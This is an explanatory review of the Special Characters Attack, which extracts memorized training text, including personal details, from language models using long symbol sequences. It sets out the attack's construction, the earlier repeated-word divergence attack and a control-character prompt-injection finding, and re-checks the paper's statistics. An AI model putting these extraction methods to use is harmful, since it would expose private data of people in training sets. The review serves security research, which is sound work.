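# The Special Characters Attack: extracting memorized training data from language models

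## Memorized training text and the repeated-word attack

The Special Characters Attack (SCA) is a method for making a large language model reproduce passages of its training text. An attacker sends the model long runs of symbols such as brackets, # or @, sometimes mixed with English letters, and searches the replies for memorized text. Bai, Pei and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Special Characters Attack* as an improvement on an earlier attack, in which ChatGPT repeated a single word until its replies turned into unrelated text.

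### Why language models memorize text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. In pretraining, the first phase of a model's training, developers have it predict the next token again and again across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a document with the tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training lowers the quantity

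L = −[log f(x₁) + log f(x₂ | x₁) + … + log f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where each f is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a model could get the best possible score on this measure by memorizing the continuation of every passage in its training data. They showed that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could recite particular passages word for word. Some were unremarkable, such as a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times in the training data, but others each appeared in only one document. Many researchers had assumed that large models memorized almost nothing, because developers trained them on enormous datasets, often in a single pass, and the models predicted unfamiliar text nearly as well as their own training text.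 GPT-2's loss was only about 10 percent lower on training text than on unfamiliar text, but that figure is an average, which can hide individual passages the model has memorized.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reviews earlier measurements showing that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and how much of the original context the prompt includes.

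A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further, first to follow instructions and then to give answers that people rate highly. This later training, called alignment, also teaches the model to decline certain requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two obstacles that alignment creates for extracting memorized text. The chat format wraps each message in markers that show whose turn it is, so a user can no longer give the model half a sentence and have it continue directly. The model may also decline to recite text that it could reproduce.

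### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Researchers measure memorization in two ways, which differ in whether the tester has the training data. Nasr and colleagues call a training passage x extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt p that makes the model generate x, written Gen(p) = x. To test for discoverable memorization, someone with the training data prompts the model with the text that precedes x and checks whether x follows. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version of this test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and requires the other 50 verbatim. SCA is an extraction attack, since sending a run of symbols requires no training text.

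Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Tests that prompted models with the true preceding text suggested that many models had memorized roughly 1 percent of their training data, but the best-known extraction attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001 percent of GPT-2's training data.

In every extraction attack, the attacker must find prompts that make the model output memorized text, then prove that the output is training data. Difficulty with either step could have caused this gap. Proof is hard because a language model can make up a fluent paragraph, including a name and a phone number, that looks just like memorized text.

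Carlini and colleagues had dealt with the second problem by hand. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, ranked them by statistical signs of memorization and picked out 1,800 candidates. One of them then searched the web for each candidate, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the real training data. These checks confirmed that 604 were memorized, only about a third of the candidates.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that this slow checking, more than weak prompts, had kept the count low. They ran the same kind of attack on nine open models whose training data is public, using random five-token snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, and searched the training data for the output by computer. From a billion tokens of output per model, they recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorized strings, which showed that the old attack had worked far better than the slow checking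 could confirm.

Discoverable and extractable memorization overlap only in part. In one set of passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, 5,010 were discoverable, meaning that the model reproduced them when prompted with the true preceding text. The extraction attack released 1,799 of those and 618 others.

### The 50-token test

In this work, an extraction counts as a success only if the output contains at least 50 consecutive tokens that appear verbatim in the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2023 paper, estimates that 50 tokens is about 38 words.

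To find a length at which two texts would not match by accident, Nasr and colleagues measured the overlap between a large training dataset and news articles written after its creation. Leaving out direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 for the threshold, to be safe. They also required the matching text to be varied, which rules out stretches of blank space and lists of numbers. This requirement is especially important for attacks built on repetition, because a reply full of repeated symbols could easily match a row of the same symbols on some web page even if the model had not memorized it.

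OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team built a substitute by combining four large public training datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into nine terabytes of text. They indexed it with a suffix array, a sorted list of the text's endings from every starting position, which lets a program look up a string like a word in a dictionary. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

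A match in this collection means that the passage was on the web, but not necessarily that OpenAI trained on that copy. Still, a 50-token match is so unlikely to be a coincidence that the model almost certainly learned the passage from somewhere. The larger error is undercounting, because the collection lacks much of ChatGPT's training data. When the team searched Google by hand for the text of 494 ChatGPT outputs, they found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70. The hand search used a slightly looser standard, since it also accepted near-verbatim matches, but the published totals are clearly lower bounds.

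### Making ChatGPT diverge

Nasr and colleagues first adapted the older attack to the chat format of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, by asking it to write out a few random tokens and continue from there. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, only 0.02 percent belonged to a memorized 50-token run. The smallest model with undisclosed training data in their comparison, which had 1.3 billion parameters, had reached 0.031 percent. A related model without the conversational training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had reached about 0.85 percent. The chat model's result alone would have suggested that alignment had solved the problem of extraction.

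The team then found that they could undo this effect by prompting the model to repeat one word w forever. The model writes w several hundred times, then suddenly switches to unrelated text, a change the team calls divergence. Most of the new text is nonsense, but a small fraction is copied directly from the pretraining data.

The repeated-word attack recovered over 10,000 different memorized examples for about $200 in queries. The 2025 paper reports 27,171 for the same sum. Roughly 3 percent of the model's output tokens under the attack were training data, 150 times the rate when it behaved as a chatbot. The baseline is the random-token experiment, so the ratio compares two research prompts and is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

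The recovered text included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, snippets of code, web addresses containing random strings, and one website's terms of service, more than 4,000 characters long. It also included personal details of dozens of people. To measure how often this happened, the researchers labelled 15,000 outputs and looked up each apparent phone number, address or name in their collection. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8 percent contained memorized details. In the remaining 14 percent or so, some details may be memorized but missing from the collection, and others may be invented, so a study that judges leaks by appearance alone may overcount them.

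Only words that form a single token caused divergence. The researchers could see this directly in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because, unlike the chat model's, its probabilities were available. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent after several thousand repetitions. Among the words that caused divergence, the most effective released over 100 times as much memorized text as the least effective.

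Nasr and colleagues also tried repeating single symbols, including # and @. In the SCA paper, Bai and colleagues claim that special characters trigger memory more strongly than ordinary repeated tokens, but in these earlier tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, symbols had no evident advantage over a well-chosen word. The chart of results appears to rank tokens from most to least productive, and the symbols fall in the middle and lower ranks, with @ next to words that released almost nothing. The tests covered only one model and one style of prompt, and Bai and colleagues arrange symbols quite differently.

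The attack also exposed a weakness in the standard test for memorization. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and prompted the chat model with the true preceding text. It completed the last 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5 percent of cases, although it had already produced all of these passages under attack. The sibling model without conversational training did so in 75 percent of cases. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an aligned model has memorized little.

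The repeated-word attack has extracted little memorized text from other systems. In the later study, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models and found that all of them diverged, some often, but almost never into memorized text. For LLaMA 65B, a large open model from Meta, the rate was below 0.14 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, but its output contained passages from just 23 training documents. The attack did not work on GPT-4, and a patch has since blocked it on gpt-3.5-turbo. Strange output is therefore weak evidence of a leak until someone has matched the text to a source.

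Language models still contain memorized text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues used quite different prompts to extract long passages of published books from four commercial models. In the most extreme case they extracted nearly all of a novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most attempts yielded far less.

### Control characters before SCA

Symbols had produced odd behaviour in ChatGPT's models before the repeated-word attack became public. In July 2023, Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, who were security engineers at Dropbox, published *Don't you (forget NLP)*, which reported a problem with control characters. These are codes for actions such as backspace or carriage return, which moves to the start of the line. The engineers were studying prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the instructions that a company has given its model. GPT-3.5 answered both of their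 questions when one carriage return separated them, but only the second when there were 350.

They then placed increasing numbers of encoded backspaces before a question, in a prompt that told the model to answer only from a supplied text. GPT-3.5 ignored the instruction when there were enough backspaces, and answered from its general knowledge. When there were thousands, it stopped answering the question at all. Asked to reveal its prompt, it recited the first hundred digits of π, and in another trial it responded as if asked about a cubic polynomial. The version of GPT-4 with the longest input limit showed similar effects, but only with far more characters.

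The engineers called these replies hallucinations and did not compare them with any training text. Nasr and colleagues had found their own exploit on 11 July 2023, eight days before the Dropbox post, but did not realize at first that the model was reproducing its training data. Several other researchers found the same exploit that August and also missed this. It is unknown whether any of the Dropbox replies contained memorized text, other than widely copied material such as the digits of π.

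## How the attack builds its inputs and counts its results

Bai and colleagues based the attack on symbols that are common in web text, such as the @ in every email address and the braces that enclose data in JSON files, a common format for structured data. A model trained on web text may learn which text usually surrounds each symbol, so a prompt made of symbols might bring that text out. The researchers call this link between symbols and text "second-order memorization" and use "first-order memorization" for word-for-word recall of a passage.

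They also had a practical reason for using meaningless input. Some commercial chatbots search the web before they answer, so a reply to an ordinary question may contain text from that search. A search for a row of brackets should return nothing meaningful, so any meaningful text in the reply is more likely to come from the model itself, although the model could still have made it up.

Some of the sample replies fit the idea. One Gemini reply opens with a row of % signs and continues as a mathematics paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which % marks a comment. Two Falcon replies open with rows of # and * and continue as program code whose comments use those characters. But a model can learn that code tends to follow a row of # without memorizing any particular file, so the samples are better evidence that the models link symbols with kinds of text than that they have memorized specific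 passages.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) has a similar name but studies a different kind of attack, which disguises harmful requests with unusual characters or encodings so that models do not refuse them.

### The three character sets

The researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which types of character appear most often in web training data. Its answer listed seven: structural symbols such as brackets, English letters, digits, special characters such as @ and #, punctuation marks, whitespace, and a mixed group of emoji and non-English characters. Because this answer wasn't based on a measurement, the researchers checked several datasets by hand before choosing three sets of characters.

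S1 contains eight structural symbols, the opening and closing forms of four kinds of bracket. S2 contains 22 other special characters, including @, # and %, and ordinary punctuation such as the comma, full stop and question mark. L contains the 26 English letters.

### Five ways to build a sequence

GPT-4 also suggested ways to combine the characters, including number progressions and anagrams. The authors could not afford to test them all and chose five simple ones. In-set sequences use one character set, and cross-set sequences mix all three:

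- In-set 1 repeats a single character c, giving c c c … c. The authors do this for every character in every set.
- In-set 2 picks each character at random from one set, giving c₁ c₂ c₃ … cₙ.
- Cross-set 1 picks each character at random from all three sets together.
- Cross-set 2 has three equal blocks, each filled with random characters from a different set. The order of the blocks varies.
- Cross-set 3 takes a Cross-set 2 sequence and derives a new one from it.

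In-set sequences come in 37 lengths from 10 to 1,024, and cross-set sequences in 34 lengths from 30 to 1,023. The cross-set lengths are all divisible by three, which keeps the blocks equal. The attack's algorithm counts length in tokens, as if each character were one token. Many models merge a run of identical symbols into fewer, longer tokens, so the actual token count may be lower.

### What the input pool contains

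The authors generated five sequences at each length. For a set of k characters, the number of in-set sequences is

N = (k + 1) × 37 × 5,

where k counts the versions of In-set 1, one for each character, and the added 1 stands for In-set 2. The paper gives the S2 total as 4,225, but this is a misprint for 4,255, the figure behind most of its S2 percentages.

| Set | Characters | In-set sequences | Sequences that repeat one character | Share |
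|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 8 | 1,665 | 1,480 | 8 in 9 |
| S2 | 22 | 4,255 | 4,070 | 22 in 23 |
| L | 26 | 4,995 | 4,810 | 26 in 27 |
| Total | 56 | 10,915 | 10,360 | about 95 percent |

The main experiment is thus largely a repeated-token attack with different tokens. Bai and colleagues note that their five methods cover the pattern of the repeated-word attack. An SCA prompt contains the repetition instead of asking the model to produce it. Nasr and colleagues had already described this form in a footnote to their 2023 paper, where they reported that they could also make ChatGPT diverge by sending one repeated token with no instruction, often with fewer than 200 repetitions.

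The pool also contains many duplicates. For each character and length, the five sequences that repeat that character are identical. The 56 characters and 37 lengths therefore give only 2,072 different single-character inputs, and the random in-set sequences add at most 555, for at most 2,627 in all. Sending the same input several times can still be useful because chat models' output is usually partly random, so the replies may differ.

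A more serious limitation is that all 1,480 repeated-character inputs in S1 use only eight symbols. If symbols differ in effectiveness as much as words did in the repeated-word attack, one or two of them could produce most of a set's result. The published tables would not show this because they give totals for each set.

The cross-set pool is much smaller. The published percentages imply three groups of 1,020, 170 and 170 sequences. One method produces 170 sequences, five at each of 34 lengths. The group of 1,020 is six times as large, which matches the six possible orders of three blocks, so it is probably Cross-set 2. The results table labels the three groups S1, S2 and L, which makes little sense for sequences that mix all three sets.

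The attack's inputs include no repeated words. According to the paper, providers had already blocked the repeated-word attack on commercial models, which made a direct comparison difficult. Repeated letters are the nearest substitute.

### The models

The three commercial models were gpt-3.5-turbo, Google's Gemini and ERNIEBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The attack sent prompts to all three through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to query the models. The paper lists the versions as gpt3.5-turbo-0515, Gemini-v1-beta and ERNIE-Bot-turbo.

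The open models in the main experiment, which anyone can download and run, were Meta's Llama-2-Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama-3-8B, Falcon and ChatGLM-6B. Smaller experiments added the plain Llama-2-7B; Vicuna-7B, which other developers had trained for conversation; and Code Llama-7B, a version of Llama for programming.

Bai and colleagues say they ran their main experiments before November 2023. A few tests must have come later, because Google released Gemini in December 2023 and Meta released Llama-3 in April 2024. All the models tested are now several generations old.

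### Two variants of the attack

SCA-LB, short for Logit Biased, changes how the model chooses its next token. A model first gives every possible token t a raw score zₜ, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. SCA-LB adds a bias bₜ to the scores of chosen tokens:

P(t) = exp(zₜ + bₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ).

The aim is to make control tokens more likely. These tokens mark a space, a new line, or the start or end of a text, and carry no meaning of their own. The researchers had noticed that Llama-2 produced more of them in response to SCA sequences. They added a random bias between 0 and 4 to each of the first 100 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. A bias of 4 multiplies a token's probability relative to that of an unbiased token by about 55.

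The authors describe these 100 tokens as control-related, but 64 of the first 100 entries in their appendix list are codes for printable characters (digits, capital letters, punctuation and other symbols). The list begins with three special markers, followed by codes for single bytes in numerical order. The experiment therefore boosted more than control tokens. It used 600 randomly selected inputs on Llama-2-7B and Code Llama-7B.

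SCA-SC (Semantic Continuation) targets commercial models. The attacker supplies some text from the web, asks the model to translate or continue it, and ends the prompt with special characters such as #. According to the paper, the model completes the task and then keeps writing, and may output training data as it does.

The only evidence for SCA-SC is four sample replies from ChatGPT, with no success rate. One reply names the wrong artist for a 2022 album by Alanis Morissette, which looks more like an invented answer than recalled text. The variant also loses the main advantage of meaningless input, because a model given real text can write something fluent on the same subject without recalling anything. The paper partly acknowledges this problem when it mentions the risk of bias.

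### What counts as a leak

Bai and colleagues report results at two levels. "Semantic output" is a meaningful reply that may contain memorized text, though nobody has confirmed that it does. "Leaked output", called a confirmed leak here, is a reply that human checkers judged to contain leaked data. The attack success rate at each level is the share of input sequences that produced such a reply.

This rate counts whole replies, unlike the token percentages for the repeated-word attack, so a reply with one leaked email address counts the same as a reply with a full page of copied text.

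The paper also counts "verbose output", meaning replies with needless repetition that fill more than about 80 percent of the maximum length. These use up the provider's computing time, but they are not evidence of memorization.

The main experiment used 10,915 in-set sequences on nine models, which makes about 98,000 replies to check. First gpt-3.5-turbo reviewed the replies, and then people checked the results. A label counted if more than two people agreed on it. For the ChatGPT results, the same model version wrote the replies and did the first review. If people saw only the replies that passed this review, they could not have found any leaks that it missed. Agreement among the checkers also has limited value, because several people can agree that a passage looks copied without knowing where it came from.

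The authors announce five kinds of confirmed leak but list six:

- personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers
- information that is easy to find with Google, such as patents
- code that is publicly available on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work
- prompt templates that appear to be preset in a chatbot service
- domain names that really exist
- chat messages that appear to come from earlier conversations.

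The evidence for these categories varies greatly. A checker can compare patents and public code in a reply with their source, so these categories come closest to the 50-token test. But the definitions set no minimum length and do not require an exact copy.

Personal information in an output has to be looked up to check whether it is real. One of the ChatGPT samples is a garbled sentence around an email address that contains the name of a cartoon villain. The address could belong to a real account or be invented, and a reader can't tell which just by looking at it.

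Real domain names are even weaker evidence. A domain name is only a few tokens long, and a model can give a well-known organization's address from general knowledge. For example, one Llama-2 sample describes UNESCO and gives its website. The web addresses that Nasr and colleagues recovered are stronger evidence because they contain random strings that a model would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

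Supposed preset prompts and past chats have no public source to check against. The authors report that ERNIEBot was especially likely to produce them, but include none of its replies among their samples. One Llama-2 sample opens by offering an updated code file, and another apologizes and presents a revised lesson plan, as if a user had asked for changes. These could be fragments of conversations in the training data, but developers train chat models to write this kind of answer, so the model could also have made them up.

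### Stricter checks and a missing baseline

In *Retracing the Past*, a later study of a different attack, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) checked replies more strictly by searching public training datasets for the text of each reply. They looked for matches of 50 tokens and also used a looser measure that allowed a few differences. They discarded any match in which distinct tokens made up less than a tenth of the total, so a 50-token match needed at least five distinct tokens to count.

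Ko and colleagues also separated divergence from memorization. They gave 500 prompts to Llama-2 70B that asked it to repeat a token, and it stopped repeating in 78 percent of cases. Some of the text that followed was memorized, but some was meaningless.

In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, so they could search that data for matches. They sent each prompt 20,000 times. A repeated-word prompt produced a match in about 8 replies (0.04 percent), and a run of 30 end-of-text markers did so in about 20 (0.1 percent). They did not test SCA, and the rates could be quite different on other models.

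Bai and colleagues could have run a similar check on at least one of their models, Falcon. Much of Falcon's training data is public, and Nasr and colleagues had included that data in their 2023 search.

The SCA paper, including its appendices, also has no baseline count of how often ordinary prompts produce replies that meet its definitions of a leak. It compares SCA sequences with random sequences, articles and code on Llama-2-7B, but measures only the probabilities of the tokens in the replies. Nasr and colleagues did have a baseline count for their attack. Chatbots often mention real websites and reproduce common code in everyday use, so without a baseline count it is impossible to tell how many of SCA's confirmed leaks are due to the special characters.

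## How much leaked, and which claims hold up

Each model received the same 10,915 in-set inputs. ChatGPT answered more than a third of them with meaningful text, but human checkers confirmed a leak in fewer than 3 percent of its replies. Confirmed leaks were rare for the other models.

| Model | Semantic outputs | Share of inputs | Confirmed leaks | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4,018 | 36.8% | 298 | 2.7% |
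| Gemini | 178 | 1.6% | 27 | 0.25% |
| ERNIEBot | 523 | 4.8% | 7 | 0.06% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 1,219 | 11.2% | 7 | 0.06% |
| Falcon | 956 | 8.8% | 10 | 0.09% |
| Llama-3-8B | 275 | 2.5% | not reported | – |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 194 | 1.8% | 2 | 0.02% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 204 | 1.9% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 322 | 3.0% | 1 | 0.01% |

The paper's counts are more reliable than its printed percentages, some of which use the wrong denominator. For Llama-2-Chat-13B, for example, the authors divided the 84 semantic outputs from S2 by the number of L inputs. They also gave the three sets equal weight when averaging their percentages, although S1 supplies only 15 percent of the inputs. For Llama-2-Chat-70B, this gives an average of 5.05 percent, when the actual rate across all inputs is 3.0 percent.

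ChatGPT produced 298 of the 353 confirmed leaks. The three Llama-2-Chat models together produced four from 32,745 inputs, or about one in 8,200. Bai and colleagues conclude that commercial models leak more than open ones, but this is true only of ChatGPT and, to a much smaller extent, Gemini. ERNIEBot had as many confirmed leaks as ChatGLM and fewer than Falcon. Gemini had the fewest semantic outputs of all nine models.

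The two measures also rank the models differently. ChatGLM had almost seven times as many semantic outputs as Gemini but about a quarter as many confirmed leaks. The authors acknowledge that it is almost impossible to verify whether the semantic outputs come from the training data, so a high count may mean only that a model tends to write fluent text when given meaningless input.

The confirmed leaks are better evidence, but the paper does not break them down by type, so it is unclear how many of ChatGPT's 298 leaks were long passages and how many were just a real domain name. According to the paper, Falcon and ChatGLM produced more links and email addresses, and Gemini was more likely to produce code.

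### Symbols and letters

Bai and colleagues claim that special characters are generally better triggers than English letters. The next table shows the semantic outputs for each character set, with the share of that set's inputs in brackets. The last column lists the confirmed leaks in the same order.

| Model | S1 (brackets) | S2 (other symbols) | L (letters) | Confirmed leaks: S1, S2, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
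| ChatGPT | 733 (44.0%) | 2,086 (49.0%) | 1,199 (24.0%) | 43, 153, 102 |
| Gemini | 10 (0.6%) | 102 (2.4%) | 66 (1.3%) | 5, 13, 9 |
| ERNIEBot | 241 (14.5%) | 256 (6.0%) | 26 (0.5%) | 3, 2, 2 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 444 (26.7%) | 537 (12.6%) | 238 (4.8%) | 2, 2, 3 |
| Falcon | 66 (4.0%) | 113 (2.7%) | 777 (15.6%) | 1, 6, 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 (3.1%) | 38 (0.9%) | 186 (3.7%) | not reported |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 103 (6.2%) | 85 (2.0%) | 6 (0.1%) | 2, 0, 0 |
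| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 116 (7.0%) | 84 (2.0%) | 4 (0.1%) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 208 (12.5%) | 109 (2.6%) | 5 (0.1%) | 0, 0, 1 |

For semantic output, both symbol sets beat letters on six of the nine models. On Falcon, letters did about four times as well as brackets and six times as well as the other symbols. Letters also led slightly on Llama-3 and came between the two symbol sets on Gemini.

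ChatGPT's confirmed leak rates are closer together, at 2.6 percent for S1, 3.6 percent for S2 and 2.0 percent for letters. At the letters' rate, S1 would have produced 34 leaks instead of 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. S2 would have produced 87 instead of 153, a gap too large to be chance if the replies were independent. But a few characters that often trigger leaks could account for it.

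Symbols made ChatGPT write meaningful text more often than letters did, but that text was no more likely to be a confirmed leak. If the checkers counted every confirmed leak as meaningful text, they confirmed leaks in 5.9 percent of meaningful replies to S1, 7.3 percent of those to S2 and 8.5 percent of those to letters.

The authors attribute Llama-3's result to special characters being less frequent in its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. This explanation is doubtful because Llama-3 shares most of its vocabulary with GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model on which symbols worked best. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta built Llama-3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merge rules, which determine multi-character tokens, to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's tokenizer.

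The paper claims that special characters are better triggers than repeated words, but it never tests the two against each other, because providers had already blocked the repeated-word attack. The published success rates aren't comparable either, because the special-character attack's 2.7 percent on ChatGPT is a share of replies, while the repeated-word attack's 3 percent is a share of output tokens.

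### Longer inputs

Bai and colleagues report that ChatGPT is more vulnerable to longer inputs. They grouped its semantic outputs into five bands by input length, but divided each band's count by the total number of inputs across all bands. This makes every rate far too low. It also distorts the comparison, because some bands cover more input lengths than others.

At each length, the pool has five sequences of each kind, with 9 kinds for S1, 23 for S2 and 27 for L. The correct denominator for a band with m lengths is therefore

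N = m × (9 + 23 + 27) × 5 = 295m.

| Length | Lengths in band | Inputs | Semantic outputs | Average printed in the paper | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 210 | 10 | 2,950 | 555 | 5.79% | 18.8% |
| 240–420 | 7 | 2,065 | 660 | 6.46% | 32.0% |
| 450–630 | 7 | 2,065 | 873 | 8.21% | 42.3% |
| 660–810 | 6 | 1,770 | 904 | 8.84% | 51.1% |
| 840–1,024 | 7 | 2,065 | 1,026 | 9.72% | 49.7% |

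The correction strengthens the claim, because the corrected rates rise by a factor of 2.6 from the shortest band to the longest, compared with 1.7 for the printed averages. But the increase stops at about 650 characters. In the last band, only S2 improved further, from 64 to 68 percent, while S1 and letters declined.

Adjacent bands in the paper share an end point, so a length such as 210 could belong to either. The table puts such lengths in the lower band. Putting them in the higher band barely changes the first four rates but lowers the last to 43.5 percent.

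This evidence covers only semantic output from a single model. The paper doesn't break down confirmed leaks by input length, so longer inputs may have led ChatGPT to write more fluent text rather than leak more data.

### Larger and aligned models

In the Llama-2-Chat family, the number of semantic outputs rises with model size, from 194 at 7 billion parameters to 204 at 13 billion and 322 at 70 billion. Almost all of the increase comes from brackets, which produced twice as many semantic outputs on the largest model as on the smallest. Confirmed leaks did not increase with size, with two from the smallest model and one from each of the others.

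The claim is plausible, since Carlini and colleagues had already found that larger versions of GPT-2 were more vulnerable to extraction. But a larger model may also be better at inventing fluent text, which would raise its semantic output without more memorization. Four confirmed leaks are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

To study alignment, the authors compared the plain Llama-2-7B with two models trained for conversation, Llama-2-Chat-7B and Vicuna-7B. They concluded that aligned models are less sensitive to letters but more vulnerable to symbols, and called this a surprising weakness of alignment.

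| Model | S1 | S2 | L | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36 (2.2%) | 61 (1.4%) | 47 (0.9%) | 144 (1.3%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 50 (3.0%) | 100 (2.4%) | 27 (0.5%) | 177 (1.6%) |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 103 (6.2%) | 85 (2.0%) | 6 (0.1%) | 194 (1.8%) |

The counts show this pattern, but the overall difference is small. The printed averages of 1.50, 1.88 and 2.69 percent exaggerate the difference, mainly because they give S1 too much weight. The authors also appear to have swapped the denominators for S2 and L for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna.

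The pattern is less clearly related to leaks, since the paper reports no confirmed leaks for the plain Llama-2 or Vicuna. Mansour and Heckel (2024) found in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* that chat models tend to respond to a single random token by greeting the user and offering help. The SCA paper doesn't specify whether such a reply to a row of brackets would count as semantic output. If so, conversational training could raise the count of semantic outputs without leaking any training data, although this would not explain why letters became less effective.

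### Mixed character sets

Cross-set inputs produced far less meaningful text than in-set inputs. The paper reports results for four models, each with 1,360 cross-set inputs:

| Model | Semantic outputs from cross-set inputs | Cross-set rate | In-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 0.07% | 36.8% |
| Falcon | 26 | 1.9% | 8.8% |
| Gemini | 12 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ERNIEBot | 4 | 0.3% | 4.8% |

ChatGPT's rate fell by a factor of about 500, which makes this the best supported of the paper's claims about semantic output. The table of confirmed leaks leaves out cross-set inputs, so the same comparison can't be made for confirmed leaks.

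Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition, since in-set inputs repeat the same symbol or similar symbols and cross-set inputs mostly do not. The published totals partly support this. Only 555 of the in-set inputs were random mixtures, so at least 3,463 of ChatGPT's 4,018 semantic outputs must have come from inputs that repeat a single character. The totals do not show how well the random in-set mixtures worked, so it is unclear from them whether similar symbols are enough or the input must repeat one identical character.

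The paper also reports that Cross-set 2, which keeps each character set in its own block, works better than the other cross-set methods. This is hard to check because the column labels in the results table do not fit cross-set inputs. If the largest group, with 1,020 inputs, is Cross-set 2, the claim is true for Falcon but not for Gemini. That group produced all 26 of Falcon's semantic outputs, but only 3 of Gemini's, while the other 340 inputs produced 9. The paper also claims that sequences work better when they end in structural symbols, but gives no figures for this.

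### Inferring the training mix

The paper's last major claim is that SCA can reveal the composition of a model's training data, which many developers keep secret. Bai and colleagues sorted the semantic outputs by language and by type of content, such as articles, code, mathematics and web pages. They found that ChatGPT tended to produce article-like text in several languages, Gemini tended to produce code, and ERNIEBot produced mostly Chinese text. This analysis uses unconfirmed replies, and they do not state how many they sorted for each model.

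German made up 9.1 percent of Llama-2's semantic outputs under SCA, and Chinese made up 5.5 percent. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, puts them at 0.17 and 0.13 percent of the training documents, so the SCA shares are about 54 and 42 times too high. Meta could not identify the language of another 8.38 percent of documents, some of which were code, but even if all of these were German, the total would still be below 9.1 percent. The SCA sample may also have been very small, since five German and three Chinese replies out of 55 would give the published shares.

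The authors also compared the share of code in the output of Llama-2-7B and Code Llama-7B. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens from a code-heavy dataset (*Code Llama*, 2023), so a working method should find a larger share of code in its output. With plain SCA, code made up 15 of 32 extracted items for Llama-2 (47 percent) and 4 of 5 for Code Llama (80 percent). With SCA-LB, the variant that makes certain tokens more likely, code made up 22 of 54 items for Llama-2 (41 percent) and 33 of 53 for Code Llama (62 percent).

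The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to estimate the training mix. With five items, the 95 percent confidence interval for Code Llama's share runs from about 28 to 99 percent. The SCA-LB samples are larger and give moderate evidence that Code Llama produces more code.

The 47 percent figure is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of how much of Llama 2's training data was code. Meta does not publish the exact share, but *LLaMA* (2023) reports that GitHub code made up 4.5 percent of the previous model's training mix. For Llama 2, code is only part of the 8.38 percent of documents with no identified language.

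The Llama-2 count also conflicts with the paper's other results. At the 1.3 percent rate in the alignment comparison, plain SCA should have produced about eight semantic outputs from this experiment's 600 inputs, not 32. The settings or counting method may have differed, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### Better-tested methods

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) treats inferring a closed model's training mix as a separate research topic. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) offered only preliminary estimates, but other researchers have tested their methods on models whose training mix is known.

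Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each of two models, starting each text from one random token and letting the model continue. They then sorted the texts with a classifier trained on the original data sources. The share of texts assigned to each source roughly matched the true training mix. The main errors were between Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered subset of it.

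Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, also corrected for the classifier's mistakes. They first measured how often it confuses each category with every other, and recorded the results in a matrix C. They then had the target model generate text from neutral prompts and averaged the classifier's predictions into a vector p. The estimated mix π is the set of shares that minimizes

‖Cᵀπ − p‖²,

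with no share below zero and a total of one. In other words, it is the mix that would best explain the classifier's output, given its known errors. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, the estimate overlapped with the published mix by 95 percent. The method did much worse with finely divided categories, reaching only 30 percent on a model trained on 87 programming languages.

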